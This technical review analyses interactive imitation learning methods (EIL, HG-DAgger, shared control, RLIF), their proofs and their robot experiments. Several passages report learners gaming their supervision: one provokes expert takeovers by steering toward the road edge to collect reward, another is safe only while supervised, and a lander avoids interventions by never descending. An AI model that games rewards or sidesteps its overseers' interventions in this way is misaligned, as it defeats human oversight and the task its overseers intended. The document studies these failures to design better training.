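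These results restore a loss measured on the learner's own distribution, which Corollary 2 lacks. Every step the learner takes has a label, because the expert's silence counts as a label. This label is weaker than DAgger's, since it records only that an action was acceptable, not which action the expert would have chosen.

In the counterexample, EIL marks "left at s0" as bad after the first run because it came just before a takeover, and the score for that action rises above B. If "right" still scores below B, the learner goes right in the next run, the human does not take over, and the problem is solved.

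### Conditions on the repair

All three hinge losses in the paper are zero if every action in every state scores exactly B, even though such a score does not distinguish good actions from bad ones. DAgger's theorem allows a surrogate loss in place of the count of mistakes only if the surrogate is never smaller than the count, and these losses can be smaller. The usual remedy is to add a margin. With max(0, 1 + B − Q(s, a)) for bad steps, and the same extra 1 in the other two losses, every violated constraint adds at least 1 to the loss. The cars in the experiments did learn to drive, so their training evidently did not end at that constant score.

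Even with a margin, a low bounds loss shows only that the score can tell good steps from bad ones along the learner's path. Take B = 0 and suppose that "right" at s0 starts with a score of 5, while training lifts "left" to 1. The learner still goes left every time, with an action it correctly scores as bad. A bad step must either score above B or incur a loss of at least 1, which gives

share of bad steps ≤ average ℓ_B + share of steps whose chosen action scores above B.

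The learner can compute the last term without the human. If that term is small, a low bounds loss means that the learner mostly stays in the region the human accepts, which is the guarantee Spencer and colleagues want. How low the loss can get still depends on the best achievable loss, as in DAgger.

The regret bound also requires convex losses. Spencer and colleagues assume that the score is convex in the learner's parameters, but this does not guarantee convex losses, because the losses for bad steps and for copying both subtract a score. A linear score, which their robot used, makes all the losses convex. Hinge losses are also piecewise linear, so Follow-the-Leader's fast rate requires an added penalty that gives them curvature. The algorithm also runs with neural networks, but the proof does not cover them.

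In practice, it is hard to decide which steps before a takeover were bad. On the robot, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 as bad, or about three metres of driving. The car's planner looks 15 steps ahead, so by the time the car is in trouble, it has usually been planning to go there for that long. They considered this delay more important than the human's reaction time. If this window is too short, the human's silence counts as approval of the actions that caused the takeover. In the counterexample, a window of zero would mark "left at s0" as good enough, and the failing policy would have no loss. If the window is too long, acceptable driving counts as bad. Spencer and colleagues report that poor choices of window gradually reduce EIL's performance to about HG-DAgger's level.

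Peer reviewers of the 2020 conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues questioned these assumptions in reviews published with it. One doubted that a real person would take over as soon as the robot left G, because people are inconsistent and their idea of "good enough" changes over time. Another asked how the method would perform if some of the data were mislabeled.

A third pointed out that an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right produces contradictory constraints. The learner can limit the harm by giving both sides the same low score and taking either. But if the constraints include a margin, the contradiction keeps the best achievable loss above zero, which loosens the guarantee.

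Staying in the accepted region is also a weaker goal than doing the task well. In the counterexample, a policy that earned −9, 109 less than the expert, would meet the threshold. A car that stands still in its lane may never alarm a human who watches only for danger. Spencer and colleagues openly accept this tradeoff, arguing that optimal behaviour everywhere would require labels everywhere.

The corollaries also don't limit what happens if the finished policy leaves the region with no human there to intervene. If 0.1% of steps are bad and T = 100, as many as 10% of runs could leave it. If each departure ruined the whole run, at a task cost of up to 100, the expected task cost would be up to 10, the same as behaviour cloning's worst case at that error rate. Copying the human's recoveries should help, but neither corollary uses this to bound task cost.

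### Experiments with a small car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using a linear score over four features: crossing a boundary, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance to the reference path. They trained it separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn. Every method started from the same very bad parameters and one full demonstration. With so few demonstrations, the experiment is close to the setting where the counterexample applies.

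In simulation, the expert was a hand-tuned version of the same score, and it took over whenever the learner's action scored above a threshold B_E. EIL learned fastest in both settings, whether measured by expert samples or by total samples. HG-DAgger roughly matched DAgger for the same number of total samples and beat it for the same number of expert samples. The metric was how much worse the learner's actions were than the expert's on a fixed set of states. It is stable, but it does not directly test how the learner behaves in states it reaches by its own mistakes.

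They also varied the threshold B_E from −1 to 1 and compared the learners after 200 steps. An intermediate value worked best. An expert who took over at the slightest fault kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, and training became much like behaviour cloning. When the expert almost never took over, the learner received neither corrections nor demonstrations and failed to learn.

A human expert then trained the physical car on the right turn, with instructions to intervene when a collision was likely or the steering was jerky. The sample counts below are those needed to learn a policy that consistently avoided collisions. Jerkiness (how fast the steering angle changes) and distance to obstacles are reported for the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

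| Driver | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 28% fewer expert samples than EIL and half the total driving, and it kept slightly further from obstacles. This reverses the ranking from the simulation. EIL steered more smoothly, however. Its steering was 18% jerkier than the human's, while HG-DAgger's was 90% jerkier, and HG-DAgger weaved through the turn. Smooth steering alone doesn't show that a policy drives well, since the cloned policy had the smoothest steering and never managed the turn reliably.

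Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's data, which consist largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL's data balance these with the stretches of smooth driving that the human approved. The pattern also resembles the counterexample. The human was told to intervene when the steering was jerky, yet HG-DAgger's policy still steered jerkily after 24 rounds. The 2020 version concludes from this experiment only that learning from recoveries alone "can harm performance". The 2021 version claims a clear boost from implicit feedback, based on identical numbers.

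One conference reviewer considered the comparison unfair because HG-DAgger had received half as many samples. That objection applies more to the sample counts than to jerkiness, which the researchers measured after 24 rounds for every method. The experiment's small size is a more serious weakness. The researchers report one value per method for a single turn, with no measure of spread, and they leave out DAgger.

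The 2020 paper also announced a user study of how demanding the supervision is and what happens with less consistent experts. The extended version instead tests a simulated inconsistent expert in a racing game that the learner sees as an 8-by-8 image. The expert was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It often gave widely different scores to states that looked alike, so it sometimes took over in good states and failed to intervene in bad ones.

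EIL and HG-DAgger at first needed fewer samples than DAgger, but both then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistent scoring, which left the training objective without a unique best solution and made the final policy depend heavily on its starting point. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, because the learner received the outputs of the expert's hidden layer as its features and had to learn only the 27 numbers of the final layer, so it could in principle have matched the expert exactly.

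## Teacher-student shared control: bounds that depend on when the teacher steps in

Corollary 2 of Spencer and colleagues guarantees low imitation loss on the human's corrections, but it doesn't show how well the learner does the task on its own. Inequalities that connect this loss to the learner's own performance come from research on teacher-student shared control in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. In shared control, a teacher supervises a student and takes over according to some rule. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares the returns of the teacher, the student and the two working together. Some of its results hold for any teacher and any takeover rule, so they also cover HG-DAgger, with the human expert π_E as the teacher and the learner π as the student.

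This setting uses rewards instead of costs. Each step earns a reward of at most R_max, and a reward t steps into the run is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. J(π) now stands for the expected return, where the return is the sum of these discounted rewards, so higher is better. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), which takes the place of the horizon T. With γ = 0.99 this sum is 100, so rewards between 0 and 1 give returns between 0 and 100.

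### From the supervised system to the learner alone

Gated training collects states from the mixture policy π_b, but the finished learner will visit the states in d_π. Theorem 3.2 limits the difference between them:

‖d_πb − d_π‖₁ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · D,

where D is the average of g(s)·‖π_E(·|s) − π(·|s)‖₁ over the states in d_πb. The double bars stand for L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 to 2. If both policies always pick a single action, the distance is 0 where they agree and 2 where they disagree. D therefore measures how differently the learner would have acted while the expert had control.

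The proof starts from a known lemma that the state distributions of two policies differ by at most γ/(1−γ) times the average difference in their actions. The factor γ/(1−γ) arises because a different action at one step can change all the states that follow. The mixture and the learner act identically wherever g = 0, so only the steps where the expert acts contribute to the average.

Suppose the expert has control on 5% of steps and the learner would have chosen a different action on 1% of those. Then D = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the two state distributions differ by at most 0.099. The cruder bound of 2p, where p is the chance of at least one takeover in a run, would be close to 2 if nearly every run contained a takeover. Theorem 3.2 gives a much smaller bound because a takeover changes nothing if the learner would have chosen the same action.

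Xue and colleagues write D as β times the average disagreement over all states, where β is the share of that disagreement that falls on steps the expert controls. They call β a weighted intervention rate and recommend keeping it low. But β can be high even when takeovers are rare. If the expert has control on 5% of steps, and the learner disagrees on 40% of those and 1% of the others, β is 0.68. A low β also doesn't show that the learner is good, because β is zero if the expert never takes over.

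The proof of their Theorem A.4 does the same for returns:

J(π_b) − J(π) ≤ R_max/(1−γ)² · D.

The second factor of 1/(1−γ) appears because a run that departs from the path it would have taken under supervision can lose reward at every remaining step. In the example, the learner alone earns at most 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 less than under supervision. A user who can observe the rewards can measure both D and the supervised system's return during training, without letting the learner act unsupervised.

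### Gates that compare actions and gates that compare values

How well the supervised system does depends on the gate. Xue and colleagues analyse two kinds. An action-based gate opens when the learner is too unlikely to choose what the expert would choose. By Theorem 3.3, the supervised system's return then stays within a margin of the expert's, and that margin grows with 1/(1−γ)². (The printed formula has the wrong sign on the term for the expert's randomness, but this does not affect the dependence on the horizon.)

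The margin applies in both directions, so a mediocre expert also limits how well the system can perform. In the paper's example, a cautious expert follows a slow vehicle and the learner wants to overtake. An action-based gate gives the expert control every time the learner pulls out, so the car never gets past, even if overtaking would earn more reward.

A value-based gate opens when the learner's choice would lose too much. Let V(s) be the return the expert expects from state s, and Q(s, a) the return from taking action a in s and then letting the expert finish. The gate opens when V(s) minus the average Q(s, a) of the learner's actions exceeds ε. This threshold is the gate tolerance, the largest loss that the gate lets pass. The full version of Theorem 3.4 in the appendix states that

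J(π_b) ≥ J(π_E) − ε/(1−γ).

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, a standard identity, to write the gap in return between π_b and π_E as a discounted sum over the steps of a supervised run. Each term is the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the expert's, assuming the expert finishes the run. Steps under the expert's control contribute nothing, and every other step contributes at most ε before discounting, so the gap is at most ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1 out of 100.

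The theorem in the main text multiplies this loss by 1 − β, but the proof does not justify that factor. The correct factor is the share of steps on which the learner has control. With the β of 0.68 from above, the published bound is only 0.32, but a learner that controls 95% of the steps and loses exactly ε on each of them loses 0.95.

This value-based gate serves the same purpose as recoverability in DAgger's proof. DAgger needs every wrong action to do little harm once the expert takes over. The gate blocks actions that would do serious harm before they happen, so the supervised system is safe even in states where one wrong action would be disastrous. An action-based gate could achieve the same linear dependence on the horizon, but only where each deviation it permits does little harm.

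Small losses can still add up to a complete failure. Suppose landing a spacecraft earns 100, and the expert could land it now but the learner hovers. Each step of hovering delays the landing and loses 1% of its value, or 1 unit. A gate with a tolerance of 1 allows every such step, so the craft never lands and the learner earns 100 less than the expert, which is exactly ε/(1−γ). *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) discusses a simulated lander whose supervisor steps in only when it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid every takeover by never approaching the ground.

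### Safety during training

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, prove a bound on risk for an action-based gate. Their gate lets an action pass if the expert would choose it with probability at least η. Let q be the largest chance, in any state, that the expert's own action leads straight to an unsafe state. The expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training is then at most

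q/(1−γ) · [1 + 1/η + γK/(1−γ)],

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate lets pass in any state. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the expert's own risk. The 1/η accounts for unsafe actions that pass the gate, which are limited because the expert would choose each of them with probability at least η and rarely does anything unsafe. The last term covers the states that permitted actions lead to, and makes the bound grow with the square of the horizon. A stricter gate, with a higher η, lowers the bound.

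The proof replaces the learner's probability of each action with 1. This is valid for discrete actions. For continuous actions, such as the steering and throttle in the experiments, it is valid only if the probability density never exceeds 1, and the theorem does not state this condition.

Even where it holds, the theorem applies only to the supervised system. It assumes nothing about the learner's skill, so it also covers a learner that would crash at once if left alone. Peng and colleagues produced such a learner when they removed the part of their method that discourages takeovers. Because the learner collected reward while the expert drove, it learned to provoke takeovers by heading straight for the edge of the road. It completed 0% of its drives when tested without the expert.

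Later driving papers also give bounds only for the supervised system. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses Theorem 3.2 to derive a lower bound for the mixed policy. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the mixed policy's return can deviate from the teacher's.

### A bound for the learner acting alone

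The two results of Xue and colleagues can be added together. The sum below is a new derivation and does not appear in their paper. The gap between expert and learner is the gap between the expert and the supervised system, plus the gap between the supervised system and the learner. If every learner action that the gate lets pass loses at most ε, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ ε/(1−γ) + R_max/(1−γ)² · D.

If γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, with takeovers on 5% of steps and 1% disagreement on those steps, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The learner acting alone therefore earns at most 11 less than the expert, out of a possible 100.

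So a learner with labels only from takeovers can have a performance guarantee, provided the human blocks every action that would substantially reduce performance. Human-gated training reduces the second term, because D is an imitation loss on the expert's steps and the regret argument behind Corollary 2 applies to it directly. Retraining does not lower the tolerance in the first term, which depends on how bad an action the human will allow before taking over.

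The guarantee means little unless both disagreements and takeovers are rare. If the learner disagreed on 10% of the expert's steps instead of 1%, the second term would be 100, and the bound would allow total failure. A stricter human lowers ε but takes over more often. With takeovers on 20% of steps and the same 1% disagreement, the second term rises from 10 to 40. This tradeoff is consistent with the simulation by Spencer and colleagues in which an intermediate threshold worked best, although they attribute that result to the variety of states the learner saw.

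If the expert never gives up control, the first term is zero, D is the disagreement on the expert's own states, and the bound is the same as behaviour cloning's, with its squared horizon. That bound is tight up to a constant, so no general argument can remove the squared horizon from the second term. If the expert never takes over, D is zero and the guarantee depends entirely on the learner never doing anything costly.

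### Who has to recover from the mistake

An extra assumption can remove it. Apply the performance difference lemma to π_b and π, again following a supervised run. Each of the expert's steps now contributes the amount by which the expert's action beats the learner's, assuming that the *learner* finishes the run. Let u_π be the most that one such swap can gain. Then

J(π_b) − J(π) ≤ u_π/(1−γ) · (share of steps where the expert has control and the learner would have acted differently).

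That share is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 in the example. If u_π = 2, the second term falls from 10 to 2 × 100 × 0.0005 = 0.1. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u_π is 100 and the term is 5. This is half the earlier figure because the lemma that Xue and colleagues rely on does not take into account that rewards here are never negative.

DAgger's recoverability u looks similar but assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake. The difference comes from which states are labeled. In the performance difference lemma, one policy always determines the states and the other finishes the episode from them. DAgger has labels for the learner's own states, so the expert can finish the episode, whereas gated training has labels for states the supervised system visits, so the learner must finish it.

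This is a much stronger requirement. If the learner cannot recover from near-failures as the expert can, one mistake may ruin the rest of the run. Copying takeovers should teach it to recover and so lower u_π, but gated training rarely tests this because the human takes over before the learner has to recover on its own.

### A gate that opens one step too late

In the two-choice counterexample by Spencer and colleagues, the learner copies every correction perfectly, so D is zero and the first term must account for the whole loss. The gate let the learner go left at s0, which lowers the best possible return from 100 to −10. The tolerance is therefore at least 110, which equals the learner's loss when it acts alone. The bound holds, but it allows the failure it is supposed to rule out.

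The value-based gate that Xue and colleagues study would have stopped the learner at s0 with any tolerance below 110, because it chooses between the expert's action and the learner's before either is executed. A human supervisor usually reacts only after the learner has acted, and may wait even longer. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models this delay as a higher threshold on accumulated error.

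Because ε is a maximum, one late takeover can make the bound useless. The proof also works with an average, which is less sensitive to rare failures. Suppose one step in 1,000 is a learner action that loses 50 and that the human fails to stop, while the learner's other actions lose nothing. The bound's first term is then 50 × 100 = 5,000 with the maximum, but 0.05 × 100 = 5 with the average loss per step.

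Measuring either number requires knowing how much return the expert would have earned from each state, which people cannot report. Xue and colleagues used a computer program as the expert and estimated its returns with ten neural networks, trained on 50,000 steps of its driving with some added noise. Their gate also opened when the ten estimates disagreed too much. Training these networks requires a reward signal, which imitation learning usually lacks.

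Even with these estimates, the guarantee in their experiments was weak. They set the tolerance to 1.2 and γ to 0.99, so the guarantee allowed the supervised system to earn up to 120 less than the expert. For comparison, the expert that Peng and colleagues trained in the same simulator earned about 392 per drive before discounting, and less after it.

### Learning to stay clear of the gate

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove a guarantee for a learner acting without a supervisor, but their learner does not copy the takeovers. Their gate estimates the probability of ending up in an unsafe state, and intervenes if the learner's proposed action raises that probability by more than η compared with a backup policy's action. The backup policy must be safe when run from the start of the task, but it does not need to be any good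 at the task. For example, if a robot must stay inside a boundary, the backup policy can just brake.

The learner trains on an altered version of the task, in which a run counts as over, with a reward of −1, as soon as the gate opens. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy with a high return in that task.

The argument for safety rests on the fact that the learner alone behaves exactly like the supervised system until the first takeover. Removing the supervisor can therefore add danger only in runs that would have triggered the gate. Triggering it costs reward in the altered task, so a nearly optimal learner seldom does. Suppose the learner's return in the altered task is within Δ of the best possible. Theorem 1 then makes two promises about the learner alone:

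- Its return is at most 2P/(1−γ) + Δ below that of any other policy, where P is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger the gate.
- Its discounted probability of becoming unsafe is at most the gate's estimate for the backup policy, plus (η + σ)/(1−γ) + Δ, where σ allows for errors in the gate's estimates.

With γ = 0.99, P = 1% and Δ = 1, the learner earns at most 3 less than the other policy, out of 100. But the safety guarantee is useless at the same Δ, because its bound on the added risk is at least 1, and a probability never exceeds 1. To keep Δ's contribution to the added risk below 1%, the learner would have to come within 0.01 of the best possible return.

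A larger penalty reduces the effect of Δ on the safety bound, because Proposition 7 in the paper divides Δ by the size of the penalty. With a gate penalty of 100 instead of 1, a Δ of 1 adds only 1 percentage point to the bound, but the factor in front of P rises from 101 to 200. The gate's threshold η must also be small, since even 0.001 adds 10 percentage points. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the learning algorithm will get within Δ of the optimum.

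The result also requires that whenever the gate blocks an action, some other action in the same state would pass. Otherwise even an optimal learner may trigger the gate, because the reward it collects beforehand can outweigh the penalty. Human supervisors easily break this condition, for example by taking over whatever the learner proposes once a car is on the roadside. The same happens at s1 in the counterexample, though a penalty would still teach the learner to go right at s0 because that yields far more reward.

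Wagener and colleagues may have seen this problem in a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple gate predicted the height after the next action and stepped in if that height was out of range. The gate prevented every violation during training, but the learner was "consistently unsafe in deployment". They suspect that in some states the gate permitted no action. Gates that predicted several steps ahead produced learners that stayed safe on their own.

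### Strong and weak teachers in a driving simulator

Peng and colleagues trained learners in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on 100 road scenes and tested them without the expert on 50 new ones. The expert, a program trained by reinforcement learning, completed 86% of its test drives. After about 11 hours of simulated driving, the learner completed 85%, compared with 66% for DAgger and 57% for behaviour cloning.

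The learner's performance depended heavily on the gate, and also on the expert. Replacing the action-based gate with a rule that stepped in whenever the car got too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road lowered the learner's success rate to 57%. With experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their own drives, the learner had more accidents during training and ended with a lower return.

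Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison in MetaDrive with strong, medium and weak experts, taken from different stages of one training run. With their value-based gate, the learner performed about equally well under all three experts and outperformed the medium and weak ones. With Peng and colleagues' method, the learner performed about as well as its expert. Xue and colleagues' method performed badly when they gave it an action-based gate, as the overtaking example would suggest.

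These learners also received the simulator's rewards, which is how they could surpass their experts. HG-DAgger gets no rewards and can only copy its expert. In the closest test to its situation, Peng and colleagues set all rewards to zero, so the learner had only the expert's takeovers to learn from. It still completed 79% of its test drives, but unlike HG-DAgger, it was also trained to reduce takeovers.

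## RLIF: treating each intervention as a penalty

If a learner trained only on takeovers never triggers one, the squared-horizon term in its bound disappears. In 2023, Luo and colleagues introduced RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), which trains the learner to avoid takeovers instead of copying them. Wagener and colleagues had also penalised takeovers, but their learner received the task's rewards as well, whereas RLIF's only reward signal is the takeover penalty.

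### From takeovers to rewards

RLIF stores every step of every run, whoever was in control. If the human takes over at step t, step t − 1 gets a reward of −1. All other steps get 0. After each round, a reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the policy on all the data so far. After taking over, the human can keep control for a few steps or hand it back almost immediately.

The algorithm estimates a value for each action in each state. Here, that value is minus the expected discounted number of takeovers if the learner takes the action and then follows its own policy. The algorithm learns from single steps by adding the step's reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state, which passes each penalty back to the actions that led to it. With γ = 0.99, an action that makes a takeover certain ten steps later has a value of about −0.90. The algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning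 it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, because the data mix the human's actions with those of earlier policies.

RLIF therefore learns from the steps that HG-DAgger discards, which contain the mistakes. In the two-choice counterexample by Spencer and colleagues, RLIF gives "left at s0" a reward of −1, so the learner soon prefers right and the takeovers stop. Expert Intervention Learning also solves this problem, but its user has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad, whereas RLIF handles this through discounting.

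The human's corrections don't need to be skillful, because the learner doesn't treat them as targets to imitate, but they still affect training. Nobody takes over while the human is already in control, so those steps carry almost no penalties, even when the human drives badly. A poor correction loses value only if it leads to another takeover after the human hands back control.

### The model of the human

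Luo and colleagues separate how well the expert acts from how well they judge. The expert acts according to π_E, which may be poor, but judges by the standards of a reference policy π_ref, which may be much better. Let Q_ref(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then following π_ref. The expert takes over with

- probability β if Q_ref(s, π_E(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,
- probability 1 − β otherwise.

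Here δ is the gate tolerance, which Xue and colleagues write as ε in their bounds. In simulation, β was typically 0.95, and the expert tolerated a loss of about 3% of the value instead of a fixed amount. Even with this fairly reliable expert, a flawless learner has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of at least one needless takeover in 100 steps.

Assumption 6.1 adopts this gate with any β above 0.5. It also requires both π_ref and π_E to be among the policies that trigger the fewest takeovers, so apart from false alarms, the expert would never interrupt a learner that followed either policy exactly.

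### The theorem and the corollary

Let π* be the best policy for the task and π̃ a policy that avoids takeovers as well as any policy can. Theorem 6.3 states that

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ min{J(π*) − J(π_ref), J(π*) − J(π_E)} + δε/(1−γ).

The first term is the shortfall of the reference policy or the expert, whichever is smaller. In the second term, ε is how often π̃ disagrees with the expert or the reference policy, whichever is more, on the states π̃ visits. Suppose γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5, and returns again lie between 0 and 100. If the reference policy earns 95 and the expert earns 94.5, the second term is 0.5 and the learner earns at least 95 − 0.5 = 94.5.

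The argument adds a step to the one for value-based gates in shared control. Since the expert's own action is always acceptable, a policy that minimises takeovers takes only acceptable actions, and only a share ε of these lose anything. Unlike the shared-control result, this one covers the learner acting alone. Its bound, like DAgger's, grows linearly with the horizon rather than quadratically.

Corollary 6.4 is the bound for DAgger-like methods mentioned earlier. Its first term contains only the expert's shortfall, so Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF "is at least as good as DAgger". But the policy in the corollary is again π̃, which maximises RLIF's reward, a reward DAgger never receives. The corollary therefore describes RLIF with an expert who judges by their own standards, not DAgger with labels for every state or a gated imitator such as HG-DAgger.

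A comparison with DAgger's own bound would not always favour RLIF. That bound has recoverability u in place of δ, and in the earlier example it allowed a gap to the expert of only 0.2. RLIF's δ may be much smaller than u, but RLIF doesn't train the policy to match anyone's actions, so its ε may be close to 1. With δ = 0.01, its bound could then allow a gap of 1.

A bandit example, which has a single state, is meant to show that the bounds are tight. One action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The reference policy picks the good action with probability 0.9, the expert picks it with probability 0.8, and δ is 0.1. The gate accepts any learner that picks the good action at least 80% of the time. A learner at 80% earns 80 out of a possible 100. The bound also allows a shortfall of 20, because the reference policy falls short by 10 and the tolerance δ adds another 10. (The printed proof adds δ to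 the reference policy's probability where it should subtract it. With the plus sign, this learner would always pick the good action, and the bound would not be tight.) A learner that always picks the good action triggers as many takeovers as the one that earns 80, so RLIF does not favor it.

### An expert who is never interrupted

RLIF is attractive mainly because the learner might greatly surpass an expert who acts poorly but has good judgement. The theorem doesn't support this, because its proof uses a different gate from the one above. In the proof, the expert takes over if the learner's action is more than δ worse than the *reference policy's* action or, under the expert's own value function, more than δ worse than the expert's action.

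Under the proof's gate, an expert who is never interrupted must be almost as good as the reference policy. Each of the expert's actions loses at most δ, measured by the reference policy's value function, so the expert's return is at most δ/(1−γ) lower. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1 point out of 100. If the reference policy earns 100, an expert who earns 15 could go uninterrupted only if δ were at least 0.85, and the theorem would then allow the learner to lose up to 85 as well.

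The gate in the experiments compares the learner's action with the expert's. Any expert passes that test, however unskilled, so a perfect copy of a bad expert gets the highest possible intervention reward. The claim that the learner comes close to the reference policy is then false. If the expert is also the judge, the two gates are the same, and the theorem guarantees that the learner comes within δ/(1−γ) of the expert.

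The algorithm also times the penalty differently from the theorem. It penalizes the step before the takeover, whereas the theorem penalizes the action that the expert rejects. These are the same if the human reacts one step after a bad action, but not if the human blocks the action before it happens.

### A learning problem that is only nearly solved

Theorem 6.3 assumes that the learner has found the very best way to avoid takeovers. Luo and colleagues separately bound how much data this takes. To come within Δ of the highest possible intervention return, some algorithm needs at most on the order of

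S·C/((1−γ)³Δ²)

steps of data, ignoring logarithmic factors. S is the number of states. C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the expert does, so it is large if the expert rarely does what the best policy does. The bound has the same form as for learning from the task's true rewards.

For a 6-by-6 grid with C = 5, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1, the formula gives 180 million steps. In practice, RLIF can need far fewer. On a grid of that size, it found the right route from takeovers alone within 20 rounds of five runs, using an exact method to compute the values. The bound applies to LCB-VI, an algorithm for finite sets of states, and not to RLPD, the neural-network algorithm used in the main experiments. Its proof assumes that a fixed share of the data comes from the reference policy, although takeovers become rarer as the learner improves.

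Nor does the paper connect the two results by showing how a learner that is *nearly* the best at avoiding takeovers performs on the task. The performance difference lemma supplies the missing step. Each action the gate rejects lowers the expected intervention reward from β to 1 − β, a drop of 2β − 1. A shortfall of Δ therefore leaves room for Δ/(2β − 1) such actions, counted with discounting. If each of them costs at most u when the reference policy finishes the run, then under the proof's gate

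J(π_ref) − J(π) ≤ δ/(1−γ) + uΔ/(2β − 1).

With δ = 0.01, β = 0.95 and Δ = 1, the learner earns at most 3.2 less than the reference policy if u = 2, but the bound rises to about 57 if u = 50. So RLIF needs recoverability too, unless it solves the learning problem exactly.

That problem can be hard in practice. In *Q-OIL*'experiments, four people supervised learners on two simulated manipulation tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps available, while HG-DAgger had some success. One possible reason is that RLIF learns slowly. Another is that people often intervene only after progress has stalled, which doesn't fit RLIF's model of when they intervene.

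### When many policies avoid takeovers

The value-based gate also assumes that the expert checks every action in every state against the task's real goal. Pronovost and colleagues analyse the case where the human reacts to less than that. Many policies may then avoid takeovers equally well, including one that never brings the simulated lander near the ground. They prove that RLIF chooses among these policies as reinforcement learning would if the reward were zero everywhere. The choice hardly matters if all of them do the task about equally well, as the value-based gate ensures. Otherwise, any rule for choosing among them will pick the wrong policy for some task.

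RIFT, a proposed remedy, adds a penalty for departing from a starting policy, such as one trained by behavior cloning. In a lander simulation with a value-based gate, RIFT succeeded in 99% of runs and RLIF in 62%. RLIF's success rate fell to 39% when the simulated supervisor reacted 16 steps late and to 1% at 32 steps, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, and RLIF's results varied widely between training runs. The comparison may also understate RLIF's performance, because the original method starts its training data with demonstrations and these experiments did not.

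Another remedy is to give the learner some information about the task. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the penalty of −1 before a takeover but adds a reward of 10 for completing the task. The paper reports a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's. The method also changes how the learner estimates values and explores, partly to cope with people's inconsistent timing, so the extra reward may not account for the whole gain.

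### Simulated experts and a real robot

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs, and hopping on one. For each task they trained three experts, ranging from nearly optimal to very poor. The table shows scores averaged over the three experts, on a scale where 100 is a good reference expert's score. For the pen task, the score is the success rate.

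| Method | Pen | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, value-based takeovers | 77.8 | 103.8 | 108.5 |
| RLIF, random takeovers | 35.1 | 67.1 | 90.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 54.0 | 36.8 | 48.7 |
| HG-DAgger, 85% random | 37.7 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| DAgger | 40.9 | 30.3 | 42.9 |
| DAgger, 85% random | 43.5 | 46.6 | 30.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 54.1 | 44.5 | 64.8 |

RLIF scored 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as the best DAgger-style method on each task, somewhat less than the two to three times that the paper claims. Its lead was largest with poor experts. HG-DAgger with random takeovers did about as well as RLIF when both used the best walker expert (112.7 against 109.0).

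In this table's version of "DAgger", the expert intervened either at random or when the learner's action differed from their own by more than a threshold. In the original proof, the expert labels every state, so the experiments don't compare gated training with that algorithm.

HG-DAgger averaged 48.7 on hopper, below cloning's 64.8. The harm came from copying bad corrections, so the gap isn't evidence that takeovers themselves do harm. Cloning has only one score per task, from initial data supplied by a strong expert, while HG-DAgger's average includes two experts who were much worse. With the best expert, HG-DAgger reached 80.3 on hopper and also beat cloning on the other two tasks. With the worst, it reached only 25.2 on hopper.

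RLIF's success with poor experts depended on a good reference value function. In the main walker experiment, this function came from a policy that scored about 110. With the weakest expert, RLIF scored 102.9 using this function, 66.8 using one trained on data from a 60% expert, and 33.6 using one trained on data from a 10% expert. The choice of learning algorithm may matter as much. With IQL, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the averages under value-based takeovers were 43.3 for pen, 38.5 for walker and 26.9 for hopper.

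A human operator then trained a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations per task. The arm worked from camera images, and the operator took over by touching a 3D mouse whenever the policy seemed to be doing badly. RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets. It succeeded in all 20 test trials, which is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. These results show that a person's takeovers can be informative enough for RLIF to learn short tasks that last at most five seconds.

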